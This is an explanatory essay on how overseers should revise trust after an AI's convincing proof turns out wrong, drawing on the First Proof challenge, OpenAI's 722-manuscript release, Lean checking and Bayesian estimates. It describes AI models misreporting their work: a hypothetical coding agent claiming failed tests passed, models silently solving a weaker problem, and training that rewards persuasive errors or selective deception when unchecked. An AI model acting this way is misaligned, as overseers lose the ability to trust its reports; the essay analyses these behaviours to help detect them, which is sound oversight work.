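# How overseers should update after discovering that an AI's convincing answer was wrong

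## What happens when a convincing answer turns out to be wrong

An overseer is the person, team or institution that decides which of an AI system's outputs to accept, reward or rely on. Overseers seldom know the correct answer in advance, so they depend on someone's judgement of whether an answer looks right. When an answer that looked right turns out to be false, the overseer may need to change several things, including how far to trust the system's other answers and how to check the next one. Research on this problem draws on probability theory, machine learning and experiments with human judges. A mathematics challenge held in February 2026 provides an unusually well-documented case.

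### First Proof and problem 2

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own unpublished research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They had already proved the answers, each in roughly five pages or less, and posted the proofs online in encrypted form. They invited anyone to try the questions with an AI system before the answers came out on 13 February.

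OpenAI ran an unreleased internal model on all ten problems and posted its attempts just after the official answers appeared. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that he and his colleagues thought six of the ten had a high chance of being correct. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, mathematicians were already pointing to possible holes in at least one of the six. By 20 February, when OpenAI published *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the list was down to five. The company had first thought its proof of problem 2 was "likely correct" but now believed it was incorrect.

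Before posting the attempts, OpenAI took feedback from experts, sometimes asked the model to expand or clarify a step in response, and passed drafts back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style. For some problems, staff picked the best of several attempts. The company described the effort as a fast sprint, less clean than a controlled evaluation. It changed its mind about problem 2 within six days because of the organisers' official commentary and further analysis by outside mathematicians.

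Problem 2 came from Paul Nelson of Aarhus University and belongs to representation theory, the study of abstract symmetries through matrices. The problem is whether a single function W, fixed in advance, can work for a whole family of representations. For each representation, there must be a partner function V such that a certain integral built from W and V is finite and never zero. Nelson proved that such a W exists.

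His commentary in *First Proof* covers trial runs on public models, not OpenAI's internal one, but it shows what a persuasive failure on this question looks like. The best attempt, by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, chose a suitable W and correctly reduced the problem to showing that a simpler integral is not zero. That integral could be zero if its complex contributions cancelled, so the attempt tried to rule out cancellation by choosing V so that the integrand is constant wherever it is not zero. No such V exists. Even in the smallest case, the integral is a Gauss sum, which adds complex numbers pointing in different directions. The attempt justified its V by citing a "standard Howe-vector existence result" with a condition that never holds.

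Nelson knew that the strategy could not work, so he found this step by looking for the first claim about V that is not true in general, rather than by checking every line with equal care. A reader without that knowledge would have seen a sensible plan, a correct reduction and a citation to a standard-sounding result. Comparing the attempt's conclusion with Nelson's would not have helped either, because both were yes and the error was entirely in the argument. OpenAI's post does not identify which step failed in its own proof.

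### Evaluators, ground truth and the false acceptance rate

An evaluator is the person or system that judges a single answer on the overseer's behalf. Here OpenAI was the overseer of its model, and the evaluators were the experts it consulted, its own researchers and, in part, ChatGPT. Ground truth is the correct answer as established by a source more reliable than the evaluator, in this case Nelson's proof and the specialists who examined the submissions afterwards. A convincing error is a wrong answer that an evaluator accepts. It becomes an exposed error once someone discovers that it is wrong. The proof of problem 2 was a convincing error on 14 February and had been exposed by 20 February.

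The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept, which is easy to confuse with the share of accepted answers that are wrong. OpenAI backed six proofs and withdrew one, so at least one in six of its accepted answers was wrong. The false acceptance rate is measured against all wrong answers, so it also depends on how many of the four attempts that the company never backed were wrong. If all four were wrong, the evaluators accepted one wrong answer out of five, or 20%. If all four were right, they accepted the only wrong answer, and the rate was 100%. Both figures assume that the remaining five proofs are sound. An undiscovered error in one of them would raise the 20% to two out of six, or 33%. An overseer who counts only exposed errors will therefore tend to put the rate too low.

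Google DeepMind's attempt at the same ten questions shows how much these counts depend on how carefully evaluators check the proofs. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* on two versions of a mathematics agent called Aletheia. Before the deadline, all three experts who quickly appraised one version's proof of problem 8 passed it. One of them later read it more closely and found gaps, "arguably errors", and the team downgraded the proof to inadequate. The team also at first guessed that a correct proof of problem 7 was incorrect, and it marked a correct proof of problem 10 as wrong because of a miscommunication with an expert. On problem 2, every expert consulted rated Aletheia's proofs correct. This suggests an AI system could produce a sound proof of that problem that month, so OpenAI's early confidence in its own proof was not obviously unreasonable.

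Ground truth can be hard to establish. Feng and colleagues gathered seven opinions on the other version's proof of problem 8, and five were that it was correct. None of the reviewers claimed to have found an error in the argument. They disagreed about how much detail an argument needs to count as a proof.

Such scrutiny also takes a lot of expert time. The organisers relied on informal discussion in an online forum for the first ten questions. For the next ten, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026, *First Proof Second Batch*) recruited thirty expert referees and assigned two or three to each of 39 AI-written solutions. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the referees met at Harvard for two days, compressing a process that takes half a year or more for a typical proof. Few overseers can arrange that much scrutiny for more than a small sample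 of what an AI produces, so they rely on the evaluator's verdict for the rest.

### How an accepted error becomes a rewarded one

Evaluators' verdicts do more than sort finished answers. Developers also use them to train models, and a common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It works as follows. A model writes two answers to the same question, and an evaluator picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score r. They fit the scores so that the probability of an evaluator preferring answer A to answer B is

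P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean that either answer is equally likely to be preferred, and a one-point lead means the higher-scoring answer has about a 73% chance. The original model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model from changing too much from its original version.

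Ground truth enters this procedure only through the evaluators' choices. Suppose evaluators compare a polished but false proof with an honest statement that the model could not solve the problem, and they prefer the false proof 73 times in 100. The reward model will learn to score the false proof about one point higher. Training will then make such proofs more common, including on questions that no person judged, because the reward model applies what it has learned to new answers.

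A simplified calculation shows when this matters most. Let an accepted answer earn a reward of 1 and a rejected answer 0. Write p for the chance that the model's answer is right, a for the chance that evaluators accept a right answer, and f for the false acceptance rate. The average reward is

p·a + (1 − p)·f.

Training can raise this sum by making answers right more often (a higher p) or by making wrong answers more acceptable (a higher f). Take a = 0.9 and f = 0.2. On questions that the model gets right half the time, ten extra percentage points of accuracy add 0.07 to the average reward, and ten extra points of false acceptance add 0.05. On harder questions, which the model gets right only one time in five, the extra accuracy still adds 0.07, but the extra false acceptance adds 0.08. The reward gained from false acceptance is therefore greatest where the model is weakest, and those are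 often the questions on which evaluators most need help. Which way training moves a model also depends on how hard each improvement is to learn, though researchers have observed wrong answers becoming more persuasive in experiments with human evaluators.

Choosing the best of several attempts has a similar effect without any training. If each wrong attempt independently has a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of four passes is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. OpenAI's staff chose among attempts this way for some of the First Proof problems, but the company does not say whether problem 2 was one of them.

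Developers can avoid relying on human judgement where a computer can check the result. Abouzaid and colleagues point to FrontierMath, whose answers are all integers or symbolic expressions, which makes its problems easy to grade automatically and suitable for reinforcement learning. A proof written in ordinary mathematical prose has no such answer key. Rewarding only the correct final verdict would have given full marks to ChatGPT's failed attempt at problem 2, which reached "yes" through a false lemma. Software can verify each step of a proof written in a formal language, but most of what people ask of AI systems has no formal version. OpenAI said that its internal model was still in training with rigour as a primary focus, but did not say how it computed the rewards. The case therefore shows that an error was accepted, but not that training rewarded it.

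### Three sources of convincing errors

Two convincing errors can look the same on the page and have quite different causes.

Some convincing wrong answers are ordinary mistakes that happen to look right. One Aletheia proof of problem 7 used the rule that the Euler characteristic, a number computed from the pieces of a shape, is multiplicative, so a shape that covers another twice over has twice its Euler characteristic. The rule holds for finite shapes but can fail for infinite ones, and the proof did not establish the finiteness it needed. Before any person read the proof, Gemini 3 Deep Think checked it under instructions to act as a journal reviewer. It rated the proof "fixable", a verdict the instructions reserved for proofs with a sound core approach, and wrote a revised version. Human experts then judged the proof critically flawed. The organisers had seen the same fallacy in trial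 runs with other models. The mistake is easy to make and easy to miss, and a model could make it without ever having been rewarded for it.

Training may also have favoured the error, because evaluators rewarded others like it. Suppose evaluators have ten minutes for each proof, enough to confirm the routine calculations but not the one difficult step. They give high marks to proofs with long, accurate calculations and a confident sentence in place of the difficult step, and a model trained on their marks will write more proofs like these. The referees in *First Proof Second Batch* described much the same pattern, with meticulous detail on the routine parts and then a key claim said to follow from "standard arguments", or a citation to a paper that does not contain the result. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* likewise describes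 crucial mistakes buried in tedious calculations. This is what one would expect if training had favoured such errors, but human authors skip hard steps as well, and a model could have learned to do this from their papers.

The remaining source is deliberate deception, in which a model gives an answer it has identified as false because acceptance serves some further end. Suppose a coding agent tests its own patch, sees the test fail, and reports that every test passed so that a reviewer will approve the work. Nothing in the First Proof record establishes a case like this, though the mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that "the models are not very honest", and contrasted them with students, who make errors without trying to. Nelson's trial runs show how hard it is to judge whether a model is being deceptive. In several of them the model let W depend on the representation, which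 turns the question into a much easier one with a well-known solution. In some of those answers the model admitted that it had solved a weaker problem, and in others it did not. The omission might have come from confusion, a habit that training had rewarded, or concealment, and an overseer cannot tell which from the text of the answer alone.

The cause of the error matters because it determines where other errors are likely to be. After an ordinary mistake, the overseer should correct it and look for the same mistake in related work, such as other proofs that apply the Euler characteristic to infinite shapes. That search would do little to find errors that training had favoured. These errors cluster in the evaluator's blind spots, so the same evaluator will approve them again on a second look, and further training on the same verdicts will produce more of them. The overseer has to repair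 the evaluator and the reward. Deception is worse because a model that deceives selectively may answer honestly whenever it expects a check, so its record on checked answers is weak evidence about the unchecked ones. Punishing only the lies that are discovered could also teach it to lie more carefully. The overseer therefore needs evidence that the model does not control, such as the raw test logs in the coding example, and should rely less on the model's own reports until that evidence is in.

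### What the overseer can change

An overseer who discovers that an AI's convincing answer was wrong can change four things. The first is how confident they are in the AI's other answers. OpenAI withdrew its proof for problem 2 but remained confident in five other proofs, and whether that was reasonable depends on how much those proofs had in common with the one that failed. The second is how much they trust the AI's future proofs before anyone has checked them. The third applies if the wrong answer earned a reward during training, in which case the overseer can revise that reward or the rule that produced it. The fourth is the evaluator, which the First Proof organisers changed when they replaced an open forum with anonymous referees.

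## What one exposed error says about the AI's other answers

The five First Proof solutions that OpenAI still backed had passed the same evaluators as the one it withdrew, and much of the evidence for them was that knowledgeable people found them convincing. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the AI is right and how often its wrong answers also convince people.

### The value of a convincing answer

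Bayes' rule gives the chance that a convincing answer is right. As before, write p for the share of answers that are right, a for the share of right answers that evaluators accept, and f for the false acceptance rate. Then

P(right, given convincing) = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·f).

Suppose an AI gets 90% of its answers right, its right answers convince evaluators 95% of the time, and its wrong answers convince them 50% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, 855 are right and convincing and 50 are wrong and convincing, so a convincing answer is right 94.5% of the time (855 out of 905). If the overseer then learns that wrong answers convince evaluators 90% of the time, the number of wrong and convincing answers rises to 90, and a convincing answer is right only 90.5% of the time. This percentage falls much further when the AI gets only half of its answers right.

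| Share of all answers that are right | Convincing answer is right, if wrong answers convince 50% of the time | Convincing answer is right, if wrong answers convince 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 65.5% | 51.4% |

The reason is easier to see in odds. The odds that a convincing answer is right are the odds for any answer, p to 1 − p, multiplied by a/f. That multiplier is 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, before the discovery and 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, after it. A multiplier of 1 would mean that persuasiveness carried no information, so the overseer now has to rely almost entirely on the base rate, the share of all answers that are right. An overseer with a 90% base rate loses little, having never depended much on persuasiveness, but at a 50% base rate it was the only reason to think a convincing answer more likely right than wrong.

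The four-point fall in the reassuring row of the table still matters to anyone who relies on thousands of answers, because it means 90 convincing errors per 1,000 answers instead of 50. The row also applies only if its base rate is the one for the kind of question at hand. An AI that is right 90% of the time overall may be right only half the time on hard questions, and overseers tend to discover convincing errors on hard questions.

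One exposed error is seldom enough to move f from 50% to 90%, though. Exposed errors all convinced someone, by definition, so an overseer who estimated f from them alone would get 100% whatever the true value. A fair estimate needs wrong answers chosen without regard to whether anyone believed them. Suppose the overseer's estimate of 50% rests on ten such answers, five of which evaluators accepted. If the new error was chosen the same way, the estimate rises to 6/11, or 54.5%. With a 90% base rate, the chance that a convincing answer is right then falls from 94.5% to 94.0%.

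The error is also a reason to lower the estimate of p, and an overseer may know neither p nor f. More directly, the overseer can check a random sample of accepted answers against ground truth. The share that fails estimates the share of all accepted answers that are wrong, so the overseer doesn't need to know p, a or f separately. However, errors rarely come to light through random samples.

### OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026

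A batch of AI mathematics much larger than First Proof shows how hard the estimate can be. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an internal model, in 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Each result used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

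Three out of 722 is 0.4%. As an estimate of the share of manuscripts that are wrong, that figure is close to meaningless.

On the day of the withdrawals, TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that mathematicians had only begun their review. An error rate should count only the manuscripts that someone has read closely. Readers also did not choose manuscripts at random. They presumably started with famous problems and their own specialities, where the error rate could be higher or lower than elsewhere.

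Reviews can also miss errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a manuscript that GPT-6 Pro drafted and then repaired after a checking system called OSVerify caught a major error. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing in the repaired version, but OSVerify then caught another error that broke the proof. If each review had an independent 60% chance of catching that error, all three would miss it only 6% of the time. More likely, similar reviewers tend to miss the same errors, so the second and third reviews added little.

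The expected number of exposed errors is N·s·d·e, where N is the number of manuscripts at risk, s is the share reviewers have checked, d is the probability that a check catches an error, and e is the error rate. Roughly 422 manuscripts have no computer-checked main result, so N can be set to 422. If reviewers had closely read a tenth of them and caught 60% of the errors, three failures would imply an error rate of about 12%. If they had read half and caught 90%, the same three failures would imply 1.6%. An overseer cannot determine from the withdrawals alone which estimate is nearer the truth.

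The three failures were also linked, because one wrong sign produced all of them and the errors in the two dependent papers were found through the paper they relied on. A similar chain of errors distorted a score in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. An agent built on the model GLM 5.3 solved 26 problems without web search and only 21 with it. Most of the gap came from one set of linked problems, where the agent with web access made a sign error early on and carried it through. Counting the lost problems as separate failures would suggest that web search makes the model worse at physics.

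The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, and the Chinese finance site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and one outdated citation among the changes. Counting those manuscripts as well gives 17 out of 722, or 2.4%, though an outdated citation is much less serious than a failed proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems, but the main conclusions of all eleven survived revision. The error rate for those papers is 100% or zero, depending on whether the overseer needs a flawless argument or only a true theorem.

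Finally, the base rate of correct answers to open problems is low before any filtering. When wrong proofs far outnumber right ones, even a strict review can leave many errors among the results it passes. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of problems OpenAI posed to the model at about 4,000. Suppose the model solved 350 and wrote a plausible but wrong proof for each of the rest, and reviewers passed 95% of the right proofs and 1% of the wrong ones. They would pass about 332 right proofs and 36 wrong ones, so about a tenth of the published results would be false. The model probably gave up on many problems without claiming a proof, which would lower that share.

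### Results with computer-checked proofs

All three withdrawn papers lacked code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, 300 main results among the 719 remaining manuscripts had been checked in Lean. An overseer should estimate the error rate for papers with Lean-checked results separately, because a sign error in an argument written in English is no evidence about an argument that a computer has checked.

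The Lean group still faces the risk that the theorem in the code differs from the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement looks correct at a glance, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of it, but it would accept a proof of a true statement that differs from the one the reader has in mind.

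Xena counted 290 results with Lean code in the October release, and in about 38 of them the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. By mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the code's theorems with the papers' for most of the remaining 252 or so, although Xena's post gives no reason to expect mismatches there.

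Experience elsewhere suggests that it is worth comparing Lean statements with the written theorems. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that people wrote and reviewed Lean versions of the main theorems of 50 papers, and AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them. This 22% error rate does not carry over to OpenAI's code, because nobody had yet proved those 50 statements and a failed proof often reveals a bad statement. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) also mentions a preprint arguing that parts of OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes proof differ from the Lean version. The preprint treats this as a separate question from whether the written proof is right. Comparing statements takes a different skill from checking proofs, and often much less time, so it makes sense to audit the statements separately and count their errors separately.

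### An estimate from hypothetical checks

For the manuscripts without Lean proofs, the Beta-binomial model gives a simple way to turn checks into an estimate. The overseer begins with a Beta distribution, which describes an uncertain rate with two numbers, α and β. These act like past results: α failures and β passes. After n further checks with k failures, the new distribution is Beta(α + k, β + n − k), and its average is

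(α + k) / (α + β + n).

Suppose the overseer starts with a Beta(1, 19) prior, equivalent to one failure in 20 checks, or 5%. Experts then thoroughly check 40 randomly chosen manuscripts, and three fail. The estimate rises to 4/60, or 6.7%. But if all three failures come from one sign error, the 40 manuscripts amount to 38 independent arguments, one of which failed, and the estimate is instead 2/58, or 3.4%.

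| Hypothetical number of manuscripts checked | Estimated error rate, counting three failures | Estimated error rate, counting one root failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| 40 | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

With 40 checks, counting three separate failures raises the estimated failure rate above the initial 5%, while counting them as one root failure lowers it. Both estimates are imprecise, with a one-in-twenty chance that the true rate is above 12.6% for three failures and above 8% for one.

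The right count depends on what the overseer wants to predict. Counting only roots, the papers whose own arguments failed, estimates how often a fresh argument fails, so it suits a new paper that shares nothing with the broken one. To forecast withdrawals, the overseer also has to count the papers that depend on the failed ones. In this example, about 382 manuscripts would remain unchecked, and 3.4% of them is 13. If each failed argument brings down one other paper on average, about 26 papers would be withdrawn, close to the 25 that the cruder count predicts. But the withdrawals would come in clumps, so an overseer who had treated papers as independent would be surprised by how many happened at once.

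Errors in different papers can also share a cause that lies outside the papers. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single agent. Separate runs make it less likely that one slip spreads between papers, unless one cites another. But the same model produced all of them, so a misconception it learned in training could appear in dozens of papers that never cite one another. The overseer would then count too many root causes, having not yet found out which failures share one.

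### Which results to recheck first

When a result turns out to be wrong, any paper that uses it may be wrong too, so the papers that depend on it directly are the first to recheck, followed by the papers that depend on those. The error doesn't threaten the papers that the result relied on, because a sound lemma is still sound when a later proof misuses it. The risk to a dependent paper varies with how it uses the failed result. It may fail entirely if it borrows the result's central construction, but it is unaffected if it cites the result only for background.

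After that, the overseer should turn to unchecked results that support many others. Leech and colleagues describe a proof about Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. As of 10 October, the proof depended on two other new results from the same release that nobody had confirmed. If each of those results and the main argument had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the proof would have only a 0.95³, or about 86%, chance of holding. It makes sense to check the two results first, because if either failed, a close reading of the 62-page main paper would be premature. The release's result about the Riemann zeta function can wait, even though four papers in the release cite it, because it has a Lean proof with a short, readable statement.

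Overseers can roughly rank results for checking by multiplying the chance that each is wrong by the number of papers that depend on it, plus one for the result itself, and dividing by the hours needed to check it. A lemma with a 5% chance of error, four papers that depend on it and a ten-hour check scores 0.025. An isolated paper with a 10% chance of error and a twenty-hour check scores 0.005, so overseers would check the lemma first even though it is less likely to be wrong.

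Overseers next check papers that use the same method or sign convention as the flawed one, even if those papers do not cite it. This search goes quickly because it is limited to repeats of the same mistake.

Software can do part of the work of rechecking results that depend on a wrong answer. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a system that checks statistics papers with Lean and language models and tracks which results depend on which. When a false lemma in a benchmark paper was corrected, the system rechecked only that lemma, in 17 minutes and for about $5. After two proofs in another paper were rewritten, checking the revision took 23 minutes, a third as long as the original check. At those prices, there is little reason not to recheck the results that depend on a failed one.

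### Whether to distrust persuasive arguments in general

Some people draw a broader lesson from being fooled. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay first posted in 2013, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described reading Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world and finding it obviously right. He then found the rebuttals obviously right, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments in that field from bad ones and should stop changing his mind because of them.

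Applied to an overseer, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. AI answers have persuaded the overseer of things that were false.
2. While they did so, they seemed just as convincing as the true ones.
3. Something that is equally likely whether a claim is true or false is no evidence about the claim.
4. The next persuasive answer is of the same kind, and the overseer has become no better at judging such answers.
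5. So the overseer should treat the next answer's persuasiveness as no evidence, and fall back on the base rate and whatever can be checked independently.

The logic is sound. The argument describes the case where f equals a, so the multiplier a/f is 1. It follows from Bayes' rule that an observation equally likely under both hypotheses is not evidence for either, so any dispute must be about the other premises.

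Philosophers study the same problem under the name "higher-order evidence", which is evidence about how well someone has judged other evidence. David Christensen (2010) gives the example of a doctor who chooses a treatment and then learns that she has been awake for 36 hours. She ought to be less sure of her choice, even though nothing about the patient has changed. John Pollock's distinction between two kinds of defeaters, or reasons to give up a belief, makes the effect more precise. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the belief. For example, someone who sees a red-looking table and then learns that a red lamp is shining on it can no longer rely on how the table looks, though it may still be red.

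An exposed error in one proof is mostly an undermining defeater for the others. It weakens the inference from "the experts were convinced" to "the proof is right", but gives no reason to think that any particular proof is wrong. The figures in the first table therefore fall towards the base rates of 90% and 50%. The fact that experts were convinced cannot push them below those rates unless wrong answers convince more often than right ones. If the error also lowers the estimate of the base rate, confidence in the other proofs falls further.

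The weakest premise is that true and false answers seemed equally convincing. A few memorable failures do not establish it, because people remember being fooled and forget the many convincing answers that were right. An overseer needs to know the acceptance rates for both true and false answers before concluding that they match. Even if the overseer accepts 95% of true answers (a = 0.95) and 90% of false ones (f = 0.9), acceptance is still weak evidence that an answer is true.

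Another objection is that "persuasive arguments" is too broad a class. Alexander had trouble with ancient history, where he could not check the sources, and that would be an odd reason for him to doubt a short calculation he had done himself. Mathematicians who accepted a false proof because of a plausible citation should trust citations less but keep trusting steps they have worked through. This objection seems right, and it greatly limits the conclusion. However, it is hard to choose the class before seeing which answers one would like to keep.

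The overseer can check this argument without relying on how persuasive it feels. They can test the premise about acceptance rates against records, and the arithmetic is easy to verify. The argument's own persuasiveness is therefore a reason to reject it only for someone who distrusts every argument.

A stronger, practical objection is that an overseer who falls back on the base rate and ignores arguments has no way to discover that the base rate is wrong. They would dismiss a true warning about a new danger as readily as a false one, and anyone who wanted the warning ignored could arrange a few false alarms first. Alexander accepted a version of this drawback and was glad that some people still take strange arguments seriously, since somebody has to find the few that are right.

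Some philosophers deny that higher-order evidence cancels good reasoning. Thomas Kelly (2010) argued that the original evidence still counts alongside evidence about one's reliability, and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio (2014) doubted that there is a coherent account of how evidence about reliability could defeat a well-founded belief. A valid proof establishes its theorem even if its reader has often been wrong. The sleepy doctor may likewise have reasoned perfectly, but she cannot tell whether she did, so she has reason to get a second opinion, which takes little effort.

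Most overseers can sensibly keep listening to the AI's arguments, trusting an evaluator's sense of conviction only as far as its measured accuracy for that kind of answer justifies. Where that trust is near zero, a decision should depend on a check that would probably have come out differently if the answer were false, such as a numerical test, a Lean proof or a calculation by someone who has not read the AI's argument.

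### When the overseer is the one in error

All of this assumes that the answer really was wrong. For TheoPhysEval, experts supplied 50 problems with solutions, and the team graded each agent on numerical answers that are hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to get several problems wrong. Chandra and colleagues then went back to the experts and found subtle mistakes in the original solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer. Astra's final score with web search was 49 out of 50.

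Whether a disagreement counts against the AI or the answer key depends on how often each is wrong. Suppose 6% of the experts' original answers were wrong, and that the AI and the experts err independently and never give the same wrong answer. Astra's error rate was 2%, so it would be right in about 75% of its disagreements with the key. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the 50 problems, an error rate of 46%, so it would be right in only 7% of its disagreements. An apparent error is therefore a stronger reason to check the key when the AI is more reliable.

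Checking only the disagreements can raise the score but never lower it. If an agent and an expert made the same mistake, nobody would recheck the answer. That should be rare for answers that are hard to guess, but some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, which could have led to the same mistake in the answer key and an agent's answer. A fair audit would therefore recheck some of the agreements too.

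Automated judges also flag errors that aren't there. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 items that an AI judge had flagged as errors in AI-written proofs, and confirmed 26. In the other three, the judge had compared the proof with a longer one by Heath that also treated a cube, and mistook the cube's absence for a missing case. The AI had proved exactly what the statement required. Human reviewers can also mistake a correct proof for a wrong one, as happened with one of Aletheia's First Proof solutions.

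Overseers should therefore treat an alleged error as provisional until someone can point to the step that fails. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) gives a usable rule for proofs. A suspicious step counts as a critical error only if the proof would break without it and a competent reader could not fill the gap by standard methods. The rule would not settle every dispute about how much detail a proof needs, but it forces the accuser to say exactly what is missing. This precision matters most before anyone acts on the accusation, because an overseer who punishes a right answer teaches the AI to reproduce the answer key's mistakes.

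### Tests for the cause of an error

Once the error is confirmed, the overseer can try to find out whether it was an ordinary mistake, one that training had favoured, or a deliberate deception. Most of the useful tests involve running the model again.

The simplest check is to repeat the question several times in fresh sessions, because a slip tends to appear in some and not others. TheoPhysEval tested an agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 with and without web access. On one problem, the agent took the wrong initial data from a related paper when it could search the web, but did not make this error when it couldn't. On another, it misstated in both conditions how fast an infinite series converges, which looks more like a stable misconception. Repetition alone cannot show where a stable error came from, because a model can learn a false belief from textbooks as well as from rewards.

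The direction and location of many errors can show whether training influenced them. Honest sign errors should spoil a result about as often as they rescue it. If 17 of 20 errors helped the answer look complete, the chance of at least that many doing so would be about 0.1% under even odds. But even odds are the wrong baseline, because a careful author notices and fixes the errors that spoil a result. A better comparison is with an earlier version of the same model, from before it trained on evaluators' judgements. If errors have since moved into the parts that evaluators skim, while the parts they read closely have improved, training is the likely cause. The overseer can also change the evaluators' known habits, for instance by having them check citations first, and see whether further training moves the errors again.

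To establish that the model was deceptive, the overseer needs evidence of what it had identified as true when it answered. Raw logs are the best source. In the earlier coding example, a log entry in which the agent mentioned the failed test before reporting success would be especially strong evidence. A mismatch between a report and its records is not enough by itself. *KAPPA* found errors in every report that its coordinating agent wrote, including suggested corrections that no reviewer had proposed and evidence credited to the wrong agent. Careless summarising would also produce such errors. Asking the model to check the false step in a new session shows only whether it can find the error, and a model that finds it on request may still have missed it the first time.

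In a stronger test, the overseer gives the model similar tasks, tells it at random that an expert will or will not check the answer, and compares the rates of false claims. Another version accepts the answer "I could not solve this" without penalty. If false claims disappear when that option is available, they were probably a response to incentives, whether learned or deliberate, since the model had some sign that its answer was inadequate. Both tests lose their value if the model recognises them as tests.

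Overseers should not settle on an explanation for an error from a single result. Suppose an overseer initially assigns a probability of 80% to an ordinary mistake, 18% to an error favoured by training and 2% to deception, then finds that the false claim appears only when the model expects no check. If this pattern would occur 10% of the time with an ordinary mistake, 20% with an error favoured by training and 80% with deception, Bayes' rule gives updated probabilities of 61%, 27% and 12%. An ordinary mistake is still the most likely explanation, but a 12% chance of deception is enough to justify pulling the raw logs for the model's other unchecked answers.

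## Weighting an AI's word by its track record

An exposed error is also evidence about the AI's future answers, many of which people will act on without checking. Track-record weighting uses an adviser's history of checked answers to decide how much its next answer counts. People do this informally with doctors and weather forecasts, and computer scientists have a precise version with a guarantee.

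### The weighted majority algorithm

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) sets out the standard method. Suppose an overseer consults several advisers, which may be AI systems, people or simple rules, on a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proof is correct.

1. Every adviser starts with a weight of 1.
2. On each question, the overseer adds up the weights behind "yes" and the weights behind "no" and goes with the larger total.
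3. When the truth comes out, the overseer multiplies the weight of every adviser that was wrong by a fixed penalty factor, here one half, and leaves the other weights alone.

If each mistake halves an AI adviser's weight, then adviser A, with no mistakes, has a weight of 1, B, with one mistake, has 1/2, and C, with three, has 1/8. A holds about 62% of the vote, B 31% and C 8%, so A can outvote the other two together. If A then makes its first mistake, its weight drops to 1/2 and its share to about 44%, and B and C can outvote it when they agree.

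A penalty factor of zero would dismiss an adviser at its first mistake. That works if one adviser is never wrong, but otherwise the overseer may end up with no advisers. One half is an arbitrary choice, and Bayes' rule suggests a better one. If the overseer thinks one adviser is reliable but does not know which, and expects that adviser to be right with probability q, each mistake should multiply the weight of the adviser that made it by (1 − q)/q. One half corresponds to a q of two-thirds. For a q of 95% the factor is 1/19, so an overseer who expects very reliable advice should react much more strongly to a single error.

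The guarantee limits how many mistakes the overseer can make by following the weighted vote. Write M for that number, m for the number of mistakes by the best adviser, and n for the number of advisers. Then

M ≤ 2.41 (m + log₂ n).

*Learning from Experts* (Charikar, 2013) gives a short proof. The weights add up to n at the start. Whenever the overseer is wrong, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong verdict, and halving that part leaves at most three-quarters of the total. After M mistakes, the total is therefore at most n(3/4)^M. The best adviser, after m mistakes, still has weight (1/2)^m, so the total is at least that. Solving (1/2)^m ≤ n(3/4)^M for M gives the bound, where 2.41 is 1/log₂(4/3), rounded. With three advisers, the best of which makes ten mistakes, the overseer makes at most 27, however many questions there are.

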